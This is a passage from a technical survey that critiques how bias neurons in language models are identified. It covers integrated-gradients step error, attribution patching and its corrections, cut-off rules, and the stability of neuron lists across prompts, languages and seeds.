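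The IG² sum uses the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. With five steps, the points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the gradients there are 1.118, 0.301, 0.065, 0.013 and 0.003. Their average is 0.300. Most of the change happens in the first step, but the sum uses only the gradient at 0.2 for that step, and by then the gradient has fallen from 2 to 1.1. With 20 steps the result is 0.450, still 10% too low.

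For $m$ steps and a gradient $g(a)$ that changes smoothly, the error over this distance is approximately

$$\text{sum} - \text{true change} \approx \frac{g(1) - g(0)}{2m}$$

With 20 steps, the error is (0.003 − 2)/40, or about −0.05. The right-endpoint rule therefore scores neurons too low when their effect levels off and too high when it accelerates. Doubling the number of steps only halves the error.

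With five steps, a midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each step, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This gives 0.500 because the errors in the two halves of a step largely cancel. If the function is smooth, the error falls with the square of the number of steps. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that the midpoint rule needs no more gradients than a one-sided rule. Using it in the IG² formula only requires replacing $k/20$ with $(k - \tfrac12)/20$. The rule loses some of its accuracy when the path crosses the kink in the absolute gap.

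An error that affected every neuron equally wouldn't change the ranking, but this one depends on how quickly a neuron's effect saturates:

| Probability as a function of $a$ | True change | Gradient × activation | 20 steps, right endpoint | 20 steps, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(2a) | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.373 | 0.381 |
| sigmoid(8a) | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| sigmoid(40a) | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.499 |

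Gradient times activation ranks the weakest neuron first. The right-endpoint rule ranks the steepest neuron last, although its true effect is well above that of the neuron ranked first. The midpoint rule still needs enough steps to capture the change, and with only five it gives the steepest neuron a score of 0.141.

On a single-neuron path, a researcher can avoid the problem by running the model once at each end. The integration rule matters more on layer and input paths, where replacing the gradients with one extra run per score would change what the score measures. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) approximates the same integral but chooses the points to minimise a bound on the error, which makes the steps short where the gradient changes quickly.

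Some researchers use far more than 20 points. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its input embeddings, uses 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. The number needed depends on how sharply the output changes along the path, so researchers have to check it for each model and target.

### Attribution patching: one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching from a single gradient. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual prompt, and $M$ is the target, the estimated change is

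$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken at $a$. The method assumes that the target keeps changing at this rate all the way to $a'$. With $a' = 0$, the estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all neurons. The saving is huge for large models: Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

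They compared estimated and true ranks in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned about important components that the method misses, because a researcher can eliminate false alarms by patching the top candidates. Many of the missed components were queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention scores. The proposed fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

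Neurons can also disappear from the ranking when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute estimates. This greatly improved the ranks of the worst-placed neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country.

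These cancellations vary from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored on a set of prompts. This is fairly encouraging for bias neurons, but their test on a set of prompts examined the choice between "a" and "an" and took replacement values from other prompts. They expect similar results for zero ablation but did not establish it.

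### What averaging the gradients improved

In circuit discovery, Hanna and colleagues' input-path average fixed some failures of the single gradient. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the single-gradient circuits preserved none of the model's behaviour until they contained 1,000 edges. Averaging avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the word embeddings to the first feed-forward block. On a task that asks which country a capital city is in, averaging increased the share of preserved behaviour by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.

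Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 integration steps on three tasks, including gender bias, and found similar circuits with any number above two. They suggest that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral, and that activations on a prompt and its counterfactual are probably closer together than an actual activation and zero. If this shorter distance explains why few steps were enough, five steps may be too few for IG², which starts at zero.

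The two-point average, which uses only the gradients on the original and counterfactual prompts, did better than a two-step sum, which uses the halfway point and the original prompt but leaves out the counterfactual end. In the sigmoid example, the two-step sum gives 0.072, while the two-point average gives 1.00. That is twice the true change, but it keeps the neuron near the top of the list. The two-point average fails if both ends are flat. For $P = \mathrm{sigmoid}(16a - 8)$, which goes from almost 0 to almost 1, it gives 0.005.

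Averaging produced better circuits even though it ranked the full set of edges less accurately than the single gradient did. The averaged scores correlated more strongly with true patching effects, above 0.8 on every task, but their overlap with the true ranking generally improved only among the top 50 or so edges. A short list of bias neurons depends on the top of the ranking, but these results are for edges and may not carry over to neurons.

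### Corrections for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear responses in the layers after the patched component. They add a second-order term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the target at $a$. One extra backward pass provides this term. They also divide its size by the size of $\hat\Delta$ to get a warning score, which is high when curvature could change the estimate substantially.

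In the sigmoid example, the warning score at the actual activation is about 4, which correctly flags the neuron as unreliable. But the corrected effect is only 0.013 in size, because the curvature, like the gradient, has nearly vanished there. Applying the correction in five smaller steps gives 0.476. Five midpoint gradients give a better estimate, 0.500, with half as many backward passes.

The multi-step correction performed well on attention heads. Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. When GPT-2 had to choose the right name, the error was 18.1% for attribution patching, 3.3% for ten-step integrated gradients and 3.0% for the five-step correction. Attribution patching ranked one head 27th when its true rank was 7th, and a single correction moved it to 12th.

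Neurons benefited much less from the single correction, which reduced errors by 56–67% for neurons scored before their nonlinear function but by only 2–7% for those scored after it, as bias neurons are. Attribution patching may therefore be more accurate for bias neurons than the sigmoid example suggests, at least when the replacement comes from a similar prompt.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 neurons per layer in models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They chose some neurons as a representative sample and the rest for their large estimates, then added the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. However, adding the same number to all unmeasured scores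 can't change their signed order. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons, so the correction is more useful for estimating effects than for choosing a short list.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods still use a single backward pass but change its rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights, the scaling factors in normalization layers and the nonlinear factor in GELU as constants when calculating a component's influence. For the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. In Pythia-70M, RelP produced neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement that preserved somewhat more behaviour than circuits from ten-step integrated gradients.

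RelP's improvement is impressive, but it holds attention weights constant, which leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where later layers attend. If a bias neuron makes the model attend more to "nurse", RelP could miss that effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found smaller gains for attention outputs. RelP's rules must also be adapted to each architecture.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, keeps the gradient through attention but flattens the softmax during the backward pass, so that influential scores no longer have near-zero gradients. It also freezes normalization factors and halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. GIM averaged 2.13 on one benchmark measure of how well circuits preserve behaviour, compared with 1.56 for Hanna and colleagues' input-path method and 0.93 for the single gradient. GIM and the input-path method were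 about equal on another measure, which ignores the signs of the scores.

For individual heads, however, Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The results are compatible because Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. GIM may suit a researcher who plans to zero a whole list of neurons, but it gives a poor estimate of what one neuron does alone.

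### Flat stretches that dominate the score

Integrated gradients should give a flat stretch of the path little weight, because the output barely changes there. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that this was often untrue for image classifiers. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its change. In Inception-v3, this point came after 28% of the path on average. The rest of the path produced a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part.

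This is possible because the scores of different pixels cancel. On a layer path, one neuron might add 0.4 to the demographic gap over a flat stretch while another subtracts 0.4. The gap stays the same, but both neurons get large scores. On a single-neuron path, no other neuron can cancel the change, so the net contribution of a flat stretch is close to zero.

Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the path before the split. They tested this by removing pixels in order of importance and in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two output curves. The area was 0.284 for the early part of the path, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the late part. Scores from the early part were also less sensitive to small changes in the image.

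This remedy has a serious drawback for neurons because it discards the part of the path nearest the actual activations and keeps the part nearest the baseline, where the model may be in a state it never reaches on real text. The split is also hard to define when an absolute gap falls to zero and rises again.

Other remedies have similar trade-offs. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the region where the output changes quickly, and *IG2* uses a different path to avoid flat regions. *IDGI* (2023) removes the part of each step that leaves the output unchanged. This has no effect on a single-neuron path because the activation can move in only one dimension. All three were developed to make image attributions clearer. For bias neurons, a midpoint rule or more steps should come first because they reduce the error without changing what the score means.

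### Masking that more steps do not remove

A low score can also be numerically exact, in which case adding steps would not change it. This happens when two neurons can replace each other and each is scored along a path that varies it alone.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied this kind of compensation by ablating individual attention heads. In models of several families and sizes, later components partly made up for the loss and sometimes overcorrected. Part of the repair came from the final normalization layer. Removing a component can shrink the running vector, and the layer then scales up what remains.

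Edin and colleagues found the same pattern within attention. In one example, two positions carry the same information and share all the weight. Suppressing either one has no effect, but suppressing both does. In real models, they selected cases where the important positions had similar effects on the output. Suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone.

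Two tests can distinguish numerical error from masking. If a neuron's score changes when the number of steps doubles, the original sum was inaccurate. If the score stays the same, but ablating the neuron together with others has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the other neurons were masking its role. A layer path can reveal some of this masking, but adding steps to the same path cannot.

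### The completeness check

A standard check on a layer path is to run the model at both ends and compare the difference in output with the sum of the estimated scores, which should match by completeness. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any mismatch equals the numerical error in the total. The check can also reveal programming mistakes, such as multiplying by the full activation when the baseline is not zero.

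It can't detect errors that cancel between neurons. Suppose two neurons both rise from 0 to 1 along a layer path and the target is

$$G = \mathrm{sigmoid}(8a) - \mathrm{sigmoid}(8b) + 0.47c$$

where a third neuron $c$ also rises from 0 to 1. The exact scores are 0.500, −0.500 and 0.470, which add up to 0.470. A 20-step right-endpoint sum gives 0.450, −0.450 and 0.470, and the total is still exactly right. The check succeeds although $c$ has overtaken $a$. It would succeed even with one step, when $a$ and $b$ score 0.003 and −0.003.

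The check is also limited to layer paths, because neuron scores on other paths need not add up to the output difference. A more direct test of a ranking is to increase the number of steps until the top of the list stops changing. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for contributions that pass along different routes through an image model, using 512 steps as the reference. The error in the total was below 1% of the output difference even at eight steps, the fewest tested. In a separate check of individual contributions, the overlap of the top contributions at 64 steps was above 0.9 for the vast majority of images. For bias neurons, comparing the top of the list at 20, 40 and 80 steps would show whether the published setting is sufficient.

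## From scores to a list: thresholds and agreement across prompts, groups and languages

Even with accurate scores, a researcher must combine each neuron's scores across prompts and then choose where the list of bias neurons ends. Liu and colleagues' lists for gender in BERT contain 1.09 neurons on average, whereas Gamboa and colleagues always list 500. Llama-3.1-8B has about 12 times as many neurons as BERT-base, so model size explains only a small part of this difference. Most of it probably comes from the rule for ending the list.

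### Where the list ends

Liu and colleagues keep every neuron whose score is at least a fifth of the highest score in the model:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2_i \ge 0.2 \max_j \mathrm{IG}^2_j$$

Gamboa and colleagues combine each neuron's scores across all prompts and take the top 500, a number they borrowed from earlier work on models of similar size. Lin and colleagues take a fixed share of the units in a layer.

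Pan and colleagues require a neuron to score more than 10% of the maximum on at least 10% of the questions (5% for Llama-3.1-8B). The second threshold is meant to remove neurons that matter only for one wording. But each demographic dimension has just 15 questions, so 10% means two questions and 5% means one, and the second threshold therefore excludes nothing for Llama-3.1-8B.

A cut-off based on the maximum is sensitive to outliers. Suppose each of five neurons has a constant score across ten prompts: 0.040 for A, 0.020 for B, 0.015 for C, 0.010 for D and 0.005 for E. If the cut-off is a fifth of the highest average, it is 0.008, and the list is A, B, C and D. If A instead scores 0.84 on one prompt, its average rises to 0.12 and the cut-off to 0.024, which leaves only A.

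| Rule | Same scores on all prompts | One outlier for A |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.2 × the highest average | A, B, C, D | A |
| Top four by average | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| At least 0.2 × the maximum on half of the prompts | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

B, C and D drop out although their scores and the order of the neurons haven't changed. The Jaccard index between the two lists is only 0.25.

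A fixed number avoids this problem but can cut the ranking at an arbitrary point. If the neurons ranked 450th to 550th have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the prompts could move many of them into or out of the top 500. Both rules also return a list even if the model has little or no bias, because there is always a highest score and always a top 500.

The length of a list based on the maximum is therefore hard to interpret. In BERT, Liu and colleagues found an average of 14.57 neurons for ethnicity and 1.09 for gender. Since the top neuron always passes, an average of 1.09 means that nearly every gender list contains only that neuron. The gender lists may be shorter only because one neuron dominates the scores and raises the cut-off for all the others, not because BERT uses fewer neurons for gender than for ethnicity.

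The same effect could explain why Pan and colleagues selected the fewest neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of their three models and the one with the least strict selection rule. Their lists, which combine neurons for gender, race and religion, contain 138 neurons for that model, 384 for Llama-3.2-3B and 723 for Qwen-3-4B. When they made either condition stricter in Llama-3.2-3B, amplifying the selected neurons generally reduced bias less. They take this as a sign that useful neurons differ from question to question.

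### Agreement across sentence templates

Liu and colleagues compared lists from different sentence templates, such as "The Gender of this lonely person is" and "This lonely person's Gender is". They kept the demographic words and the type of adjective the same and counted the neurons that the lists had in common. Dividing this number by the average length of a list gives the share that recurs:

| Model | Dimension | Neurons per list | Shared across templates | Share |
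|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ethnicity | 14.57 | 10.97 | 75% |
| BERT | Physical appearance | 2.91 | 2.13 | 73% |
| BERT | Politics | 3.49 | 2.31 | 66% |
| RoBERTa | Ethnicity | 14.05 | 8.01 | 57% |
| RoBERTa | Physical appearance | 3.17 | 1.13 | 36% |
| RoBERTa | Politics | 4.75 | 3.06 | 64% |
| FairBERTa | Ethnicity | 13.92 | 8.09 | 58% |
| FairBERTa | Physical appearance | 3.04 | 1.27 | 42% |
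| FairBERTa | Politics | 5.13 | 3.79 | 74% |

They conclude that the neurons "remain almost the same" across templates, which is too strong. Three quarters is good agreement for BERT, but for physical appearance in RoBERTa, nearly two thirds of the list depends on the wording. Their definition of overlap could mean overlap between pairs of templates or across all 17 at once. If it means all 17, the agreement is considerably better than these percentages suggest.

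The templates have the same adjectives and the same two answer words as well as a shared stereotype, so a neuron that favours "Asian" over "European" in any sentence would recur across them. Recurrence is therefore not enough to support Liu and colleagues' argument that recurring neurons must relate to social bias and not to sentence structure.

Wording can reverse the gap the scores are meant to explain. Veloso and Schütze asked Olmo-7B, "Usually, what gender (men or women) are doctors?" The model gave "men" a probability of 16.2% and "women" 12.6%. With "women or men" in the brackets, "men" got 11.0% and "women" 16.3%. A neuron that pushes towards "men" would widen the gap on the first prompt and narrow it on the second, so if the scores use the absolute gap, the neuron could be near the top of one list and missing from the other.

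### Agreement between groups

Lists for different judged pairs (two demographic words with one type of adjective) share almost no neurons. In BERT, the average overlap is 0.34 neurons for ethnicity, 0.04 for physical appearance and 0.01 for politics. Two random lists of $a$ and $b$ neurons from a model with $N$ neurons would share $ab/N$ on average. For ethnicity, this is 14.57²/36,864, or about 0.006, so the observed overlap of 0.34 is still nearly 60 times the chance level.

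The result for politics casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the low overlap as evidence that different biases involve different neurons. Two pairs of demographic words and six types of adjective give 12 judged pairs, which allow 66 comparisons. In 30 of these, the demographic words stay the same and only the adjectives change, for example from "lonely" to "lonelier". If the average covers all 66 comparisons, an average of 0.01 amounts to about one shared neuron in total. The lists would then stay mostly the same with a new template but change almost completely between "lonely" and "lonelier", although a stereotype about lonely people should apply to lonelier people too.

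The absolute gap may partly explain this if the group that is ahead changes between positive and negative adjectives. Such a change seems less likely between "lonely" and "lonelier".

Overlap between groups was higher in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (Voria, Openja and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,018 stereotypes in nine categories, such as the idea that young people lack a work ethic, and used a language model to write ten sentences for each. The sentences leave out the group, and the score attributes the probability of the missing word rather than a gap between groups. For comparison, the researchers also ranked neurons by activation alone. The percentages below are again the number of shared neurons divided by the average list length.

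| Model | Score | Neurons per list | Shared, same relation | Shared, different relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | Integrated gradients | 2.49 | 60% | 11% |
| BERT-base, cased | Activation | 41.47 | 69% | 57% |
| BERT-base, uncased | Integrated gradients | 2.05 | 62% | 17% |
| BERT-base, uncased | Activation | 54.58 | 71% | 53% |
| BERT-large, cased | Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 59% | 15% |
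| BERT-large, cased | Activation | 88.41 | 68% | 42% |
| BERT-large, uncased | Integrated gradients | 1.28 | 50% | 6% |
| BERT-large, uncased | Activation | 5.42 | 96% | 92% |

Voria and colleagues emphasise that lists from integrated gradients share far fewer neurons with one another than lists from activations do. This is partly because the lists are much shorter. The percentages are more informative, and they show that integrated gradients is slightly less consistent across sentences about the same relation but separates different relations much better. Neurons with high activations are often the same whatever the stereotype.

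Voria and colleagues later switch off longer lists, which contain about 13 to 18 neurons on average for each of the nine categories in the original models. The overlap figures are for the very short lists, so we can't use them to judge how stable the longer ones are.

Overlap between relations can also change for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Voria and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large to classify software developers' texts by sentiment, tone, incivility or type of requirement. With the same stereotype prompts, the overlap between different relations rose from 15% to between 28% and 34%.

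### Languages and kinds of bias

Gamboa and colleagues compared lists of 500 neurons, so the overlap between two lists is the number of shared neurons divided by 500. Between languages, it ranges from 6.6% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 30.6% for Chinese and English in Llama. Between kinds of bias, such as age and disability, it ranges from 11.4% to 80.8%.

All of these overlaps are far above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share about 0.1%, or half a neuron. A stricter comparison draws both lists from the last two layers, where most of the listed neurons lie. Those layers have 28,672 neurons, so the random lists would share 1.7%. The lowest overlap that Gamboa and colleagues mention for two languages in Llama is 12%, so the concentration in those layers alone does not explain the overlap. However, the shared neurons may be very active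 on any prompt.

The percentages are higher than the corresponding Jaccard indices. An overlap of 30.6% means the two lists of 500 neurons share 153. Together they contain 1,000 − 153 = 847 different neurons, so the index is 153/847, or 0.18. For the highest overlap, 80.8%, the index is 404/596, or 0.68.

Gamboa and colleagues infer that the models link different kinds of bias more closely than biases in different languages. But the lists for age and disability both come from English, Chinese and German sentences, while the lists for English and Chinese have no language in common. A simpler explanation may therefore be that two kinds of bias share neurons that process a particular language or the format of the task. A researcher could test this by comparing age and disability bias within English alone, and age bias alone between English and Chinese.

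The low overlap for Filipino has a similar problem. Gamboa and colleagues' Filipino sentences cover only gender and sexual orientation, which make up about a third of their Chinese and German sentences, so the Filipino list would differ from the Chinese one even if the model treated the two languages identically. They suggest a different explanation, that models encode bias differently in languages with little training data. Using only gender and sexual orientation prompts in every language would remove the difference in topics.

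### Stereotypes and ordinary knowledge of gender

High overlap can also be a problem. Veloso and Schütze compared the top 100 neurons for prompts with a stereotype ("The nurse identifies as") and prompts whose noun specifies the gender ("The sister identifies as"). The two lists overlapped strongly in both Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Overlap was also higher between prompts that call for the same type of answer, such as a pronoun, which suggests that many of the neurons relate to the answer rather than the reason for it.

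For example, one neuron near the top of Olmo-7B lowers the logits of "she", "her" and "woman" and raises those of "spokesman" and "handsome". It is on the pronoun lists for stereotypes, names, gendered nouns and explicit words such as "female". It seems to be involved whenever the model chooses a gendered pronoun, but a researcher who looked only at the stereotype list might call it a bias neuron.

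### Why late layers dominate

In most published lists, the neurons come mainly from the last few layers. Liu and colleagues found 55.7% of their selected neurons in the last of BERT's 12 layers and 36.4% in the last layer of RoBERTa, compared with 8.3% for a random list. Gamboa and colleagues found a large peak in the number of selected neurons in the last two of Llama's 32 layers. They also scored Olmo at eight stages of post-training, and the distribution over layers hardly changed.

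Liu and colleagues suspect that late neurons matter more because they are closer to the output. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that single early neurons have only a marginal effect on the output. If they are right, early neurons score low because each has little effect in the model, not because of the scoring method.

High scores in the late layers don't show that the stereotype originates there. Liu and colleagues score neurons only at the blank, so an early neuron that responds to "lonely" at that word never enters the ranking, even if it influences the answer. When Vig and colleagues patched activations at the occupation word, they found the largest effects in the lowest layers. A zero baseline may also favour late neurons. If activations grow with depth, a late neuron scores higher than an early one with the same gradient.

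The dominance of late layers may have little to do with bias. Voria and colleagues report that their neurons had nearly the same distribution over layers as the neurons Dai and colleagues found for facts. A researcher could test this further by scoring the gap between two words with no social meaning, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday". If late layers dominate there too, their share in a list of bias neurons reflects word prediction in general.

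The score doesn't always favour late layers, and the distribution across layers varies by model. In Llama, the neurons for disability bias are more concentrated in early layers, including the first two. In FairBERTa, the retrained version of RoBERTa, the first two layers hold 26.0% of the bias neurons, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa, and the last layer holds 26.4%, compared with 36.4%.

Liu and colleagues describe the change in FairBERTa as a migration of bias neurons from deep to shallow layers. But the lists contain only about ten neurons on average, so the larger share in the first two layers amounts to an increase from 0.3 to 2.6 neurons. Retraining may also have lowered the highest score in the late layers, and with it the cut-off, in which case early neurons could enter the list without any change in their own scores. Comparing the early neurons' scores directly would show whether they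 gained influence.

### Specific neurons or noise

If two groups' lists barely overlap, the model may use different neurons for each group, or the lists may be so noisy that two lists for the same group would overlap just as little. The 12% overlap between the Chinese and Filipino lists fits either explanation.

We can distinguish differences between languages from noise in the choice of prompts by randomly splitting the prompts for one language. Suppose we divide the Filipino prompts into two halves and list 500 neurons from each. If the halves share 80% of their neurons and each shares 12% with a Chinese list, the difference between the languages is real. If the halves share only 15%, we can learn almost nothing about language from the 12%. Each half should contain as many prompts as the Chinese set, because averages over fewer prompts are noisier. Researchers in circuit discovery resample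 their prompts to test stability.

The comparisons across sentences come close to such a test. In BERT-base, 60% of the neurons recur within a relation and 11% between relations, which is decent evidence that the lists are partly specific. Gamboa and colleagues report no overlap within a language or within a kind of bias. Some of their results in Llama look as if noise played a role:

| Kind of bias | Prompts in all languages | Average overlap with other kinds, Llama | Average overlap with other kinds, Olmo |
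|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 184 | 14.2% | 38.6% |
| Age | 265 | 25.5% | 42.4% |
| Religion | 293 | 22.4% | 48.6% |
| Class | 543 | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Nationality | 554 | 38.2% | 39.7% |
| Gender | 1,078 | 34.5% | 44.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 1,372 | 28.5% | 37.3% |

In Llama, the three kinds of bias with the fewest prompts have the lowest overlap, as we would expect if small sets of prompts gave noisier lists. In Olmo, however, religion has the highest overlap despite having few prompts, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The possible noise also makes the unusual early layers for disability in Llama less convincing, since that list comes from the fewest prompts.

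Very small probabilities may also add noise. Veloso and Schütze consider the neurons they identified less reliable for prompts that ask for a name, where the expected answer had an average probability of about 0.2% or less.

A list that passes the split test could still include neurons that respond to something other than the stereotype. Replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" keeps the stereotype but changes the answer words, so neurons tied to particular words should drop out. Another check is to remove the adjective, as in "The Gender of this person is", which leaves the same answer words without the stereotype cue. Neurons that score just as high on this prompt as on the one with "lonely" probably reflect a general preference for one of the words.

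## Agreement across resampled data, seeds and method variants

Splitting a set of prompts in half is one way to find out how much of a neuron list is noise. Researchers also report agreement "across seeds", which can mean several things. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so two runs with different seeds differ in the program's random choices. Integrated gradients makes no random choices, so with the same model, prompts, baseline and number of steps, it returns the same scores every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Perfect agreement across five such runs would therefore provide no information about the neurons.

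### What a seed can change

| What the seed controls | Example | Effect on an integrated-gradients ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Scoring a random 500 of 1,700 prompts | Can change it |
| Noise in the baseline | Adding random numbers to the word embeddings | Can change it |
| Starting point of a search | Learning by trial and error which connections to keep | None, because there is no search |
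| Evaluation | Sampling text from the model after an ablation | None, although the measured effect can change |
| Training | Training BERT again from new random weights | Changes the neurons themselves |

Testing a model five times with the same list of bias neurons switched off measures how repeatable the effect is, but not how stable the list is.

### Retrained models have different neurons

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Neuron 5 in one BERT therefore has no particular relation to neuron 5 in a separately trained BERT. If we compared lists of 100 neurons from two separately trained copies of BERT-base by number, we would expect them to share about 0.3 neurons, even if both copies treated gender the same way. Fine-tuned copies of one model are easier to compare, because they start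 from the same trained weights and their neurons probably keep similar roles.

To compare separately trained models, a researcher first has to match their neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens, in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. In the follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

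Most bias neurons may therefore have no counterpart in a retrained model. If universal neurons were as common among bias neurons as elsewhere, a list of 500 bias neurons would contain 5 to 25 universal ones. The share could be higher, because Gurnee and colleagues found that some universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a particular set of words, as a neuron that promotes female pronouns would.

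The amount of bias can also differ between copies of a model pretrained with different seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured gender bias in such copies of BERT on a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to. The average score was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the expected spread would be only 0.05. Lists of bias neurons from two copies could therefore differ because the models differ, even if the scoring method is perfectly reliable.

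Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found seed effects even in models trained on random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer version of it ten times each on sequences of words or punctuation marks, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, ranked first. The tokens and positions most often ranked first differed between seeds by more than chance could explain. These scores are for input tokens, but neuron scores could vary between fine-tuned copies in the same way.

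Resampling the prompts while keeping the model fixed avoids these problems, so it is the right first test of whether a list is reliable for one particular model.

### How much scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied resampling in detail, but for edges, the connections between a model's components, and on tasks unrelated to bias. The tasks required the model to name the person who receives an object, produce a verb that agrees with its subject, or give a year later than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

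In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact patching effect of every edge on every prompt for the name and year tasks, and compared these effects with single-gradient estimates. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation of the scores across prompts by the size of the average score:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was often close to 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for the estimates. The estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their averages were smaller by an even larger factor.

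Some of this variation is real. A neuron that matters for "nurse" and not for "engineer" has a high CV even if every score is exact. A high CV also doesn't make the average unreliable if there are enough prompts. With $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\mathrm{CV} \cdot |\mu|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 prompts and a CV of 1, this is a tenth of the average. Whether an error of that size changes the list depends on how close the neuron is to the cut-off. Suppose a list includes every neuron whose average score over 100 prompts exceeds 0.030. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of making the list are:

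| True average score | CV of 0.5 | CV of 1 | CV of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| 0.031 | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| 0.029 | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.020 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Neurons just above and just below the cut-off often swap ranks, even with a CV of 0.5. If many neurons score near the cut-off, two lists can overlap poorly even though the ranking is mostly sound.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

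To see how the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped their prompts, drawing 100 datasets with replacement, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each dataset. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the original prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
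| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Recipient's name | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient's name | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Recipient's name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
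| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Overall average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The bootstrap average of 0.561 slightly overstates the agreement because it includes a perfect score for GPT-2 small on verbs, where the circuit has a single edge. Without that case, the average is 0.50. On the five combinations that also have paraphrases, the bootstrap average is only 0.43.

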